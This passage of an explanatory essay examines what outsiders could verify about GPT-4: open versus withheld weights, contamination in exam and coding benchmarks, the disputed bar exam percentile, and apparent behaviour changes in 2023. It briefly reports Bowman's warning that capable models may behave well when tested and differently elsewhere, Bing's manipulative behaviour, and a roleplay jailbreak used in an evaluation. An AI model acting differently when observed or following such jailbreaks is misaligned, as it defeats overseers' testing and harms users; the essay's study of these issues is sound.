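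Publication did let researchers answer other questions. They can search BLOOM's training data for a particular test question to check whether the model was trained on it. Pythia's developers took copies of their models from late in training, finished training them on text with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and found that this could reduce measured gender bias. The experiment showed that changing the data changed the models' behaviour, though it didn't show what had changed inside the network. That might have been enough for Schmidt's purposes, but nobody outside OpenAI could run the same experiment on GPT-4.

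Secrecy is therefore only part of the problem. Much of what the critics wanted to do requires disclosure, but disclosure alone would not explain the model.

### What outsiders cannot do without the model

Secrecy also matters because outsiders need the weights to study a network from the inside. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles compared more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights with more than 130 that used closed models. They identified kinds of research that are possible only, or mainly, when the weights are public. Because they chose the 250 for needing the weights, the totals don't measure how much research secrecy prevents, but they do show that a good deal of research depends on this access.

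Researchers can study BLOOM or Pythia in place of GPT-4, and may learn methods that also work on GPT-4. But they cannot assume that findings about one model hold for another. GPT-4 had abilities that the open models of early 2023 lacked, and those were the abilities that worried the letter's signatories.

The letter itself had this problem. It warned about a system that even its makers did not understand, but part of its evidence was an experiment that outsiders could not repeat because of corporate secrecy. To support its claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", the letter cited a study of GPT-4 by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* does not accept this evidence, because nobody outside the two companies had the version of GPT-4 that the researchers tested or the data OpenAI had trained it on.

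In written testimony to Congress, Bender noted that people can infer some of what is in OpenAI's undisclosed training data from what its systems produce. If a model reproduces a long passage from a novel word for word, the novel or a long extract from it was almost certainly in the data. The method can't show that a text was absent, because a model may have trained on a passage and still fail to reproduce it.

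The argument from intrinsic opacity is also narrower than it seems, even if both premises are true, because it covers only claims about behaviour in untried conditions. Many of the facts that critics wanted from OpenAI, such as the share of Polish text in the data, are about how people built the model. People can check those facts from records without having to explain the network.

### The case against publishing the weights

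If outsiders need the weights, OpenAI could have published them. The main objection, apart from the help to rivals, is that nobody can undo the release. While OpenAI runs GPT-4 on its own computers, it can correct a dangerous fault for every user at once or withdraw the model, but it can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. As Vincent reported, Meta's language model LLaMA had leaked online a few weeks before GPT-4 came out, and Meta could not recall the copies.

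A company that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot undo publication. This is a reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, and it becomes stronger as models become more capable. The uncertainty that Bowman described also strengthens it, because if users can discover an important ability months after release, a developer cannot be sure what a model can do when it publishes the weights.

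Waiting also means that some research doesn't get done in the meantime. People still dispute whether that research would produce better safeguards. Forward Future's *The refusal nobody tests for* quotes a defender of Anthropic's position who doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. His doubt is reasonable, because public weights help people who want to remove a refusal as well as people who study it, and someone removing it needs to succeed only once.

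However strong this objection is against giving everyone a copy of the model, it is much weaker against letting a few auditors examine the model under supervision.

### Relying on a model without knowing its mechanism

Another reply is that people can rely on GPT-4 without seeing inside it, because they already rely on many things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. They still do not know exactly how lithium steadies mood in people with bipolar disorder, but they prescribe it because trials have shown that it helps. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the drug and which get a dummy pill, so a large difference between the two groups is good evidence that the drug works, whatever the mechanism. On this view, the first premise of the argument from intrinsic opacity is too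 demanding, since good enough tests can justify relying on a model that nobody understands.

The comparison holds for some uses of a language model. A hospital might want GPT-4 to sort incoming letters by department. Suppose it tests the model on 1,000 past letters, picked at random, and finds 20 mistakes. The true error rate is then probably between 1% and 3%, and if clerks make more mistakes than that, the hospital has a good reason to use the model. The result should carry over to new letters because they will resemble the old ones, nobody is writing letters to trick the model, and staff will notice when one arrives in the wrong place. The model also has to stay the same, as a pill does.

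The comparison gets weaker as the range of uses grows. Even in medicine, a trial provides little evidence about people unlike its participants. In the late 1950s, companies sold the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women without having tested its effects on unborn children, and thousands of babies were born with severely malformed limbs. A drug has a limited list of approved uses, and regulators can add warnings for groups that the trials left out. But a general chatbot receives requests of every kind, so much of its use falls outside what its developer tested.

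People also look for a model's failures on purpose. If a drug harms one patient in a million, it will go on harming about one in a million. Suppose one prompt in a million gets a model to give instructions for a weapon. A tester who tries 3,000 random prompts has about a 0.3% chance of finding one. But once somebody finds one and posts it online, everyone who wants the instructions can use it, and the original rate no longer predicts how often the model will give them. The closest parallel in medicine is antibiotic resistance, where doctors do expect old trial results to go out of date.

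Unlike a pill in a drug trial, a model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Bowman warned that more capable models are better at recognising the circumstances of their training, and so are more likely to learn to behave well there and differently elsewhere. He thought such problems had probably played some part in the manipulative behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had tested extensively before launch.

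Safety claims are particularly hard to support with behavioural tests because they are often claims that a model cannot do something. Bowman considered success on a well-designed test much more reliable evidence than failure. A model that solves a problem has shown that it can, unless it had memorised the answer, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt. The hospital was testing for success, whereas someone who wants to show that GPT-4 cannot help make a biological weapon has to rely on failures.

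The medicine comparison also does not justify OpenAI's secrecy. A regulator may approve a drug whose mechanism is unknown, but only after the manufacturer discloses what is in it, how it is made and what happened to the patients in the trials. No law required OpenAI to give a regulator anything similar before it released GPT-4.

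## GPT-4's exam and coding scores and the suspicion of contamination

OpenAI's best-known evidence of GPT-4's abilities was its test scores, and within days of the release people suspected that some of the questions were in the model's training data. That data included a great deal of internet text, and past exam papers and their answers are easy to find online. Nobody outside the company could search the data for a particular question, but outsiders found other ways to check the scores. These methods worked much better for programming problems than for exams.

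### How OpenAI searched for test questions

OpenAI ran its own check for contamination and described it in an appendix to the technical report. It had four steps:

1. The company removed all spaces and symbols from the test questions and from the pre-training data, leaving only letters and digits.
2. It picked three stretches of 50 characters at random from each question, or took the whole question if it was shorter than that.
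3. It flagged the question as contaminated if any of these stretches appeared in the training data.
4. It threw out the flagged questions and worked out the score again from the rest.

With spaces and symbols removed, two passages could match even if their layout differed. Fifty characters without spaces is about ten English words, and two unrelated texts rarely share a stretch that long unless both quote the same source.

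If the training data contained a full copy of a question, every stretch would match and the check would flag it, but the check could miss a partial copy. If 30% of a question's possible 50-character stretches appear in the data, each of the three draws misses with probability 0.7. All three miss with probability 0.7³, or about 34%, so the check catches the question about 66% of the time. If only 10% of the stretches match, it catches the question about 27% of the time.

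OpenAI could have fixed this by drawing more stretches, but the check would still have missed reworded questions. A question of 400 characters contains 351 overlapping stretches of 50. One changed letter alters at most 50 of them, so with more stretches drawn, a single typing error would almost never hide a question. Eight changed letters, one in every fifty, would alter all 351. Someone who retells an exam question on a forum in their own words changes far more than eight letters, so the check would probably miss it.

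Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, criticised the method soon after the release in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They called it "superficial and sloppy" and objected that it would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. It would if the changes were close enough together, as they often are in a short maths problem. They recommended measuring how similar two texts are in meaning. Software can do this by turning each text into a list of numbers and computing the distance between the lists. They admitted that somebody would still have to decide how similar is too similar, and that there is no objective answer.

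OpenAI acknowledged that its check could miss contaminated questions and flag clean ones. The check used only the question and any accompanying text, not the answers. A literature question that quotes a famous poem could therefore count as contaminated even if the exam was not in the training data.

OpenAI did not check the human-feedback data from the second stage of training for test questions. It argued that this dataset was vastly smaller than the first-stage data and unlikely to contain any particular question. That would be a good argument if the data were a random sample of text, but some of the feedback came from ChatGPT users, and typing in exam questions was a popular way to try it out.

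### Scores with and without the flagged questions

OpenAI worked out two scores for each exam, one on all the questions and one without those it had flagged, and used the lower one as its headline result. It concluded that contamination had very little effect overall. These are some of its figures:

| Test | Share flagged | Score on all questions | Score without flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
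| LSAT (entrance exam for American law schools) | 39% | 163 | 169 |
| HumanEval (short programs in Python) | 25% | 67.0% | 65.58% |
| GRE Writing (entrance exam for graduate schools) | 100% | 4 out of 6 | No questions left |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 out of 400 | 298 out of 400 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 0% | Rating of 392 | Rating of 392 |

The LSAT result looks odd because GPT-4 scored higher when the questions flagged for contamination were excluded. A model that had memorised answers should score lower without the questions it had seen. GPT-4 answered 76% of all the multiple-choice questions correctly and 83.61% of the unflagged ones. Since 39% of the questions were flagged, it must have got only about 64% of those right.

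This result doesn't show that contamination was harmless, although OpenAI could reasonably say that it doesn't look like cheating. The two groups contain different questions, and the flagged ones may have been harder. The LSAT attaches several questions to one passage, so a single passage in the training data could have led the check to flag a whole group of difficult questions. If GPT-4 would have got 50% of the flagged questions right without having seen them, and seeing them raised this to 64%, then contamination added more than five correct answers to its total, and OpenAI's table would show the same figures.

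A similar problem arises if the check misses many reworded questions. They stay in the supposedly clean group, so the model will score about the same on both groups even if memorization helps it a great deal.

Measuring the effect of contamination properly would require training a second GPT-4 without the test questions and giving both models the same exam, which nobody could afford for a model of this size. So publishing the training data would have let outsiders find out which questions were in it, but not how much each one had helped. OpenAI could not tell either, because nobody could look inside the network and determine whether an answer came from memory or from working the problem out.

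GPT-4's HumanEval score fell slightly when OpenAI removed the flagged problems. The scores before and after the removal imply that GPT-4 solved about 71% of the flagged problems and 66% of the others. Only about 41 of HumanEval's 164 problems were flagged, so the five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The detailed tables also contain a small mistake that anyone with a calculator can find. A column labelled "degradation" is supposed to show the score on clean questions minus the score on contaminated ones. For the LSAT that would be about 83.6 − 64.1, or 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI printed 10.01%, which is the change relative to the overall score:

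83.61 / 76.00 − 1 = 10.01%

The HumanEval figure, −2.12%, comes from the same formula (65.58 / 67.0 − 1). A positive "degradation" therefore means that the score improved, and the LSAT entry is only about half the gap that the caption describes. This doesn't overturn OpenAI's argument that the figures were positive about as often as negative, because both formulas always give the same sign. But a reader who relied on the caption would think the results on flagged and unflagged questions were much closer than they were.

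OpenAI left BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks that many researchers contributed for testing language models, out of its results. During its contamination check, it found that parts of the collection had accidentally got into the training data, and it decided the problem was too serious to correct for. The makers of BIG-bench had tried to prevent this by putting a canary string, a unique code that developers can search for, in every file. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues point out in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* that a canary string protects a test only if developers know about it and choose to filter out the files that contain it.

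### Old and new programming problems

Outsiders could use programming contests to check for contamination without access to GPT-4's training data, because the problems have dates. The website Codeforces publishes a few new problems for each contest, runs the competitors' programs on test cases, and makes everyone's solutions public when the contest ends. GPT-4's training data mostly stopped in September 2021, so it could have included solutions to problems from before that date but probably not to later ones.

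In March 2023 Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems on the site. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Luck is a very poor explanation, because if the problems' age made no difference, the chance that the ten it solved would all be old ones is 1 in 184,756.

Narayanan and Kapoor report in AI Snake Oil that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. The change came within about a week of OpenAI's announced cutoff. They also gave GPT-4 the title of a Codeforces problem, and it replied with a link to the contest in which the problem had appeared. The model had no internet access, so it must have learned the link in training.

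Narayanan and Kapoor said in the same post that these results did not mean OpenAI's own Codeforces score was too high. OpenAI had used ten recent contests, each with about six problems, and gave the model ten attempts at each problem. It simulated the contests many times to calculate an Elo rating, which rises when a competitor does better than expected from its current rating. GPT-4's average rating was 392, below the 5th percentile of competitors, and it solved nothing in about half of the simulations. Memorising old problems could not have inflated this score, and the low rating agrees with He's result on recent problems.

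Horace He's experiment was more relevant to the tests that OpenAI had not restricted to recent questions. It showed that GPT-4 could appear competent on old programming contest problems and fail on similar new ones. GPT-4 might also do worse on new exam questions, but exams rarely come in a long dated series that would let someone check.

#### The larger studies

Twenty problems are enough to rule out luck but little else. For example, the newer Codeforces problems may have been harder. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, most of them at the company Abacus.AI, tested this possibility on thousands of problems in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, first published in 2023. They used the dated version gpt-4-0314 so that others could identify the model.

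The researchers compared 6,738 Codeforces problems from before GPT-4's September 2021 training cutoff with 1,378 from after it. They asked GPT-4 to write a program for each problem and recorded the share of test cases that the program passed. They also counted how often the problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, a site where people publish code. If GPT-4 was relying on memory, it should do better on problems that appear often on GitHub, but only on those from before the cutoff, because it had not seen copies of the later ones.

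They found that before the cutoff, each step up on a logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions multiplied GPT-4's odds of passing a test case by 1.045. After the cutoff, the multiplier was 1.000, meaning no effect. The odds are the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing, so a model that passes half its test cases has odds of 1. Five steps up the scale would raise those odds to about 1.25 (1.045⁵) and the pass rate from 50% to about 55%.

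Popularity therefore had a real but modest effect. Memorisation could still have had a large one, because the number of GitHub mentions is only a rough guide to how often a solution appeared in OpenAI's data. Many mentions may have been in lists of problems without solutions, and some solutions would have come from Codeforces itself.

Roberts and colleagues also checked whether the problems had changed, and found no significant difference between the two periods in the mix of topics or difficulty ratings. Google's Code Bison, with an assumed cutoff in February 2023, showed a similar pattern around that date. A change at Codeforces in September 2021 would not explain the Code Bison pattern, but there were too few problems from after February 2023 to be confident in this result.

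Two of their other tests fit the idea of memorisation less well. When they asked the models to recall each problem's title from its number, the problem's popularity on GitHub made no difference. When they asked for the tags that Codeforces attaches to problems, such as "graphs", the models did worse on the popular ones. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people who copy a problem often leave out the tags. This is plausible, but they only thought of it to explain an unexpected result.

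Their second set of problems came from Project Euler, a website of difficult maths puzzles. The answer is usually a single number, and people normally write a program to find it. Roberts and colleagues asked the models for the number without letting them run a program. GPT-4 solved some of the older puzzles, and its odds of solving one rose by 47.8% with each step up the GitHub scale. It solved none of the 73 puzzles published after the cutoff.

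The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly anybody could solve these puzzles without a computer. The successes are stronger evidence, because a model that gives the right nine-digit answer to a puzzle that needs millions of calculations, without doing them, has almost certainly seen the answer.

*Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, December 2023) reported a much larger drop than the GitHub effect alone would suggest. The researchers, mainly at Microsoft, tested a later version, gpt-4-0613. They submitted its programs to Codeforces and counted only those that passed every test case.

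| Difficulty | Solved, October 2010 to September 2021 | Solved, October 2021 to November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81.42% | 11.73% |
| Medium | 43.72% | 0% |
| Hard | 11.41% | 0% |

The gap remained when GPT-4 had five tries at each easy problem. It solved 94% of the old problems at least once, compared with 20% of the new ones. Its programs for new problems also failed more often on the first test case, which is usually the example printed in the problem. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had trouble understanding new problems.

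They concluded that GPT-4 might rely too heavily on patterns from its training. At the 11.73% success rate they reported for new easy problems, a model would have about a 29% chance of failing ten in a row, so He's result of 0 out of 10 did not mean that GPT-4 could solve no new problems.

### New problems that GPT-4 could solve

The best evidence against the suspicion of contamination comes from Microsoft's "Sparks" paper on GPT-4. To avoid problems the model might have seen in training, the researchers collected 100 that the website LeetCode had posted after 8 October 2022, more than a year after GPT-4's cutoff. GPT-4 solved about 38% of them on its first attempt, roughly the success rate of the site's human users.

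Memory of LeetCode's own pages can't explain why GPT-4 does well on new LeetCode problems. But LeetCode helps people prepare for job interviews, and it doesn't choose problems for their originality. A company may have been asking a question for years, and applicants may have discussed it online, before LeetCode posted it. Codeforces problems are more likely to be original, because a contest is unfair if some competitors already know the answer. They also tend to be harder, so GPT-4 could do well on new LeetCode problems and badly on new Codeforces ones without either result being wrong.

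Teachers could also avoid old questions by using an exam of their own. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) criticized OpenAI for not making its exam data available, which made its results hard to replicate. The researchers gave GPT-4 their own university algorithms exam, and it scored 24 out of 40, about the same as their average student. ChatGPT with the older GPT-3.5 had scored 20.5. Unlike in the main experiment, the graders knew which answers came from GPT-4, so they may have been a little too kind or too strict.

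GPT-4 also kept some of its ability on the problems that Roberts and colleagues studied. Among problems published after its training cutoff, it still did better on those that people find easier, as a programmer with limited skill would. The most reasonable reading is that GPT-4 could solve some new programming problems, mainly simple ones, and that its results on old problems made it look much better than it was.

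It is harder to say whether the exam scores have the same fault. In March 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor thought OpenAI was unlikely to have avoided contamination in tests whose questions it could not separate by date. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) presented the Codeforces result as evidence of contamination, but said "we can't be sure" about the legal and medical tests.

### The bar exam percentile

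GPT-4's most famous score, on the bar exam, had a problem other than suspected contamination. OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 ranked around the 90th percentile, based on a score of 298 out of 400. The exam gives 200 points for multiple-choice questions and 200 for essays.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave several reasons to doubt GPT-4's reported bar exam percentile. GPT-4 scored 80 percentile points above GPT-3.5 on the bar exam but only 40 above it on the LSAT. Half of the bar exam is writing, and GPT-4 scored far below the 90th percentile on other writing tests. OpenAI named its sources for the percentiles on other exams, but none of those sources covered the bar exam. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles for it.

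He found the likely origin in a footnote. The researchers who had run the simulated exam for OpenAI wrote in a draft paper that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from "a recent exam administration". Illinois had published such charts for its own, similar exam, and the one for February 2019 put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

February is a misleading month to choose because most people take the bar exam in July, and many who take it in February are retaking it after failing the previous summer. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 people were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile on the Illinois chart for July.

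Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 would rank among people taking the exam for the first time. Official data gave him their average on the multiple-choice half, 143.8. The examiners scale the essays to have about the same average, so he doubled this to get 287.6 for the whole exam. He assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and worked out its width from the passing score and the pass rate in New York. The percentiles he published imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's lead over the average is then

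(298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.3 standard deviations

and about 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point.

Some of those first-time test-takers fail and never become lawyers. To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed every score below 270, the most common passing mark. About 31% of the curve lies below 270, so GPT-4 beat 62 − 31, or 31, of the remaining 69 in every hundred. That puts it at the 45th percentile. (The abstract of his article says 48th, but his own table and this calculation both give 45th.)

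| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th | About 95th | About 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The researchers who ran the original test rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to *Stellar or so-so?*, a VnExpress news report on the dispute. They have a point, because no comparison group is the only correct one, and his figures for first-time test-takers depend on his assumptions about the curve. But the 68th percentile comes directly from the July chart and doesn't depend on those assumptions. OpenAI had described its percentiles as conservative, yet its bar exam figure was close to the most flattering one available.

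Public information was enough to settle this dispute. A percentile depends on the model's score, which OpenAI had published, and on the scores of the people in the comparison, which the examiners and Illinois had published. It doesn't depend on GPT-4's size, training data or inner workings. OpenAI could have prevented the dispute with one line in its report naming the chart.

#### Repeating the exam

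Martínez also checked the score itself. For the multiple-choice half, he bought the official questions and followed the original researchers' well-documented method. He ran the test 50 times with different settings, and GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 75.7% in the original study. This is one of the few headline figures about GPT-4 that an outsider confirmed, and he needed only black-box access to do it.

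The wording of the prompt mattered more than the small difference between the two studies. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when Martínez asked it only to answer the question, and 79.5% when he told it that it was taking the bar exam and gave it sample questions with model answers. Among first-time test-takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles on the multiple-choice half.

Martínez was much less sure of the essay score of 140. Official graders follow detailed guidelines for each essay. The original researchers reported no such guidelines, and instead compared GPT-4's essays with good answers that the state of Maryland had published. Maryland says these answers came from people who passed and are neither average nor perfect, but it doesn't give their marks. Martínez argued that the mark GPT-4's essays deserved was therefore unclear.

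Repeating the exam cannot rule out contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will give them again. OpenAI's table shows no contamination for the bar exam, but *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a study of how to train smaller models for the same exam, notes that nobody can independently verify this. Narayanan and Kapoor inferred from OpenAI's acknowledgement of its collaborators that somebody had written a new exam for GPT-4. They were wrong about at least the multiple-choice half, which used official questions that the examiners had already released. Those questions were sold, not freely available on the web, which makes contamination less likely but not impossible.

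Even without contamination, a score of 298 would not show that GPT-4 could do the work of a lawyer who had scored 298. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that bar exams overemphasize subject knowledge relative to practical skill, and that language models are especially good at recalling knowledge. Martínez added that people take the exam without books, while GPT-4 stores much of its training text in its weights.

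### Dated tests and OpenAI's audits in 2026

Since 2023, researchers have made comparing old and new problems a regular test. LiveCodeBench, which American researchers launched in 2024, collects new problems from three contest sites, including Codeforces and LeetCode, and records the date of each one. Testers can use only the problems that appeared after a model's training cutoff, and move the starting date forward for models with later cutoffs.

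A dated test doesn't require access to the training data, but it does require the true cutoff date, which usually comes from the developer. Testers can roughly check that date by looking for a sudden drop in scores, as Narayanan and Kapoor did with GPT-4. Roberts and colleagues warned that a developer may also train on some text from after the cutoff, as OpenAI did with a small amount for GPT-4, and that somebody has to keep writing good new problems. Testers can instead keep a test secret, but then outsiders must trust whoever holds the questions.

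Fixed public tests still remained popular, and the best known for programming was SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug report in a public software project. The model has to repair the program, and automated tests check whether it succeeded. OpenAI had released this version in 2024, after hired programmers screened the tasks.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. It also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 82 (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

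The two faults make each other worse. A test that accepts only the original programmer's repair will pass a model that remembers that repair and fail a skilled model that solves the problem another way. If the 82 faulty tasks rejected every other solution, a model with perfect skill and no memory of the answers would score about 84%. A score above that would be evidence more of contamination than of ability.

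The company Scale AI had tried to avoid the problem by building SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. Some of its tasks come from public projects whose licences might discourage companies from training on the code, and others come from private code that is not on the web. OpenAI also audited this benchmark in 2026.

Anyone can check OpenAI's claims about the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, because the tasks and tests are public. It is much harder to check which tasks a closed model saw in training, unless the developer lets an auditor search the data.

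## Whether GPT-4 got worse between March and June 2023

By July 2023 many regular users of GPT-4 were convinced that it had got worse since its release, and some thought OpenAI had weakened it to save money. Business Insider reported that Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president of product, had denied this on Twitter, writing, "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber." A study published that month found that GPT-4 had gone from recognising almost every prime number to recognising almost none. The study showed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed a great deal, but it did not prove Welinder wrong, because it did not show that the model had lost an ability. On programming problems, the newer version was probably at least as good as the old one.

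### Two snapshots and four tasks

OpenAI let programmers use fixed, dated versions of its models, called snapshots. The first snapshot of GPT-4, gpt-4-0314, came out in March 2023 and the next, gpt-4-0613, in June. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave both snapshots the same questions and did the same with two versions of GPT-3.5. These were GPT-4's results in the first version of the study:

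| Task | Questions | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 500 | Correct answers | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Easy programming problems | 50 | Programs that LeetCode accepted as written | 52% | 10% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Direct answers | 21% | 5% |
| Visual puzzles | 467 | Exact solutions | About 25% | 27.4% |

The programming problems were the newest easy ones on LeetCode, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. On the prime numbers, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%, while GPT-4's fell.

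GPT-4's answers about primes also became much shorter, even though the researchers had asked it to think step by step. Its answers averaged 821 characters in March and fewer than 4 in June, when they were usually just "No".

### A test on which every answer was yes

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out the main flaw in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. All 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. Consider two models that know nothing about prime numbers and give the same answer every time:

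| Model's answer | Score on 500 primes | Score on 500 composites | Score on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "not prime" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A model that labels every number prime cannot tell primes from composites (whole numbers above 1 that are not prime), and neither can a model that labels every number composite. If an update turned the first model into the second, its score on the primes would fall from 100% to 0% without any loss of ability.

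To check this, Narayanan and Kapoor tested both versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". The longer answers from March contained little arithmetic. For 19997, the model correctly listed the numbers it would have to divide by, then stated, without doing any of the divisions, that none of them divided it evenly.

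They argued that an update should leave a model's abilities about the same even if its answers change a lot, because developers repeat the fine-tuning but not the pre-training. They inferred this from how companies usually work, since OpenAI had said very little about how it made the June version.

Chen and colleagues revised the study by October and added 500 composites. With these included, GPT-4's score fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, close to the 50% a model would get by always giving the same answer. In June, GPT-4 recognised only 12 of the 500 primes, so 499 of its 511 correct answers were for composites, and it must have answered "not prime" to 987 of the 1,000 numbers.

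The March figure is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's account. If GPT-4 again got 488 of the primes right, it must also have got 352 of the composites right, or 70%. A model that nearly always answers "prime" could not do that.

The choice of composites probably explains the difference. About 67% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, so the last digit is enough to rule them out as primes. On 500 primes and 500 random composites from this range, a model that checked only the last digit and otherwise answered "prime" would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had prevented this shortcut by leaving out every number with a factor below 30. The March version may therefore have recognized the easy composites and guessed on the rest. That would be more than the June version did, but much less than one would expect from a score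 of 97.6%.

### Programs that failed because of their formatting

The programming score fell mostly because of formatting. The June version put a line of three backticks before and after its programs, which many websites use to mark text as code. Chen and colleagues had asked for the code only and submitted each reply unedited to LeetCode, which rejected the programs with the extra marks.

The study counted a program as a success only if LeetCode accepted it, which required passing the site's tests. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore not quite right to complain that the study didn't check whether the code was correct. But a correct program with backticks around it counted as a failure, so the score did not distinguish bad code from bad formatting.

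When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version's score rose from 10% to 70% (35 of 50 problems), while the March version's stayed at 52% (26 of 50). The nine-problem difference could be due to chance in such a small set, but it doesn't suggest that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

The formatting still mattered to people whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically, because their programs could stop working overnight. Formatting could also make the newer version look better. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 inside a ready-made program that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, the March version got only 1.2% exactly right, partly because it did not write its answers in the form the program expected. The June version got 37.8%.

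### What remained after the revision

The best evidence that GPT-4 had become less useful for some purposes came from a new maths task. To test whether a number is "happy", you add up the squares of its digits and repeat this with the result. If you eventually reach 1, the number is happy. For example, 19 gives 1 + 81 = 82, then 64 + 4 = 68, then 36 + 64 = 100, and then 1. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count happy numbers, with and without an instruction to reason step by step:

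| Prompt | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| With the instruction | 83.6% | 35.2% |

The two versions did about equally well without the instruction. Adding it, a popular way of getting better answers, raised the March score by 56.6 percentage points but the June score by only 3.2. The June version usually answered that there was just one happy number.

This still doesn't prove that the June version couldn't do the task, since a different prompt might have got it to write out the steps. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor called this problem prompt sensitivity, meaning that a test may measure the effect of its wording and not something about the model. For a user whose old prompt had stopped working, it may not have mattered much whether the model couldn't do the task or just needed a different prompt.

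Chen and colleagues thought GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. In one test they asked it to answer yes or no in square brackets, and its success rate fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. The June version used the brackets but capitalized the first letter of the word, which shows how much a score can depend on a strict marking rule. Other failures were more serious. When told not to say "sorry" or mention being an AI model, GPT-4 obeyed 74% of the time in March but only 19% in June.

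Some of the changes were probably intentional. The researchers also put the sensitive questions inside a popular jailbreak, a story in which the model plays a chatbot without morals. GPT-4 answered 78% of these in March and 31% in June. It also answered 97.6% of the questions in an opinion survey in March but only 22.1% in June. A safety test of the March version would therefore have been a poor guide to the June version.

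To see how much of the change could be due to chance, Chen and colleagues ran the opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, so chance can't explain most of the change.

An overall score can hide changes too. GPT-4's score on questions from the American medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. A hospital that had checked the March version's answers on particular topics would have had to recheck them.

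### Why outsiders could not find the cause

OpenAI had announced the June snapshot on 13 June in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). The post described an "updated and improved model" with function calling, a feature that lets a model write its output in a form other programs can use. Software set to use "gpt-4" without a date would switch to the new version automatically two weeks later. OpenAI did not list the other changes in the model's behaviour.

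In a note added to the post on 20 July, OpenAI said that most of its measures had improved but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". The note did not identify those tasks or give the size of any decline. Programmers who needed consistent results could ask for a dated snapshot, which OpenAI promised not to change in ways that affected its output.

An OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment on the study for Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, and outside experts could only guess at the cause. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thought that OpenAI might have reduced other abilities by making the model safer. Kapoor suggested that the new fine-tuning data contained more composite numbers than primes, which would have changed the model's default answer. Both ideas fit the published answers, so outsiders could not use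 those answers to choose between them.

OpenAI could have checked Kapoor's explanation by searching its fine-tuning data for questions about prime numbers, and it could have published its own test results for both versions. Its secrecy was therefore a large part of the problem. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, and thought people were noticing its flaws now that the novelty had worn off. He still considered the lack of release notes perhaps "the biggest story here".

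Even full disclosure might not have explained everything. Knowing what was in the fine-tuning data would not show why it made the network stop writing out its reasoning. Zaharia wondered how well developers themselves could detect such changes, or keep a model from losing some abilities while tuning it for new ones. If OpenAI had never tested GPT-4 on happy numbers, it may not have known about the drop until outsiders measured it.

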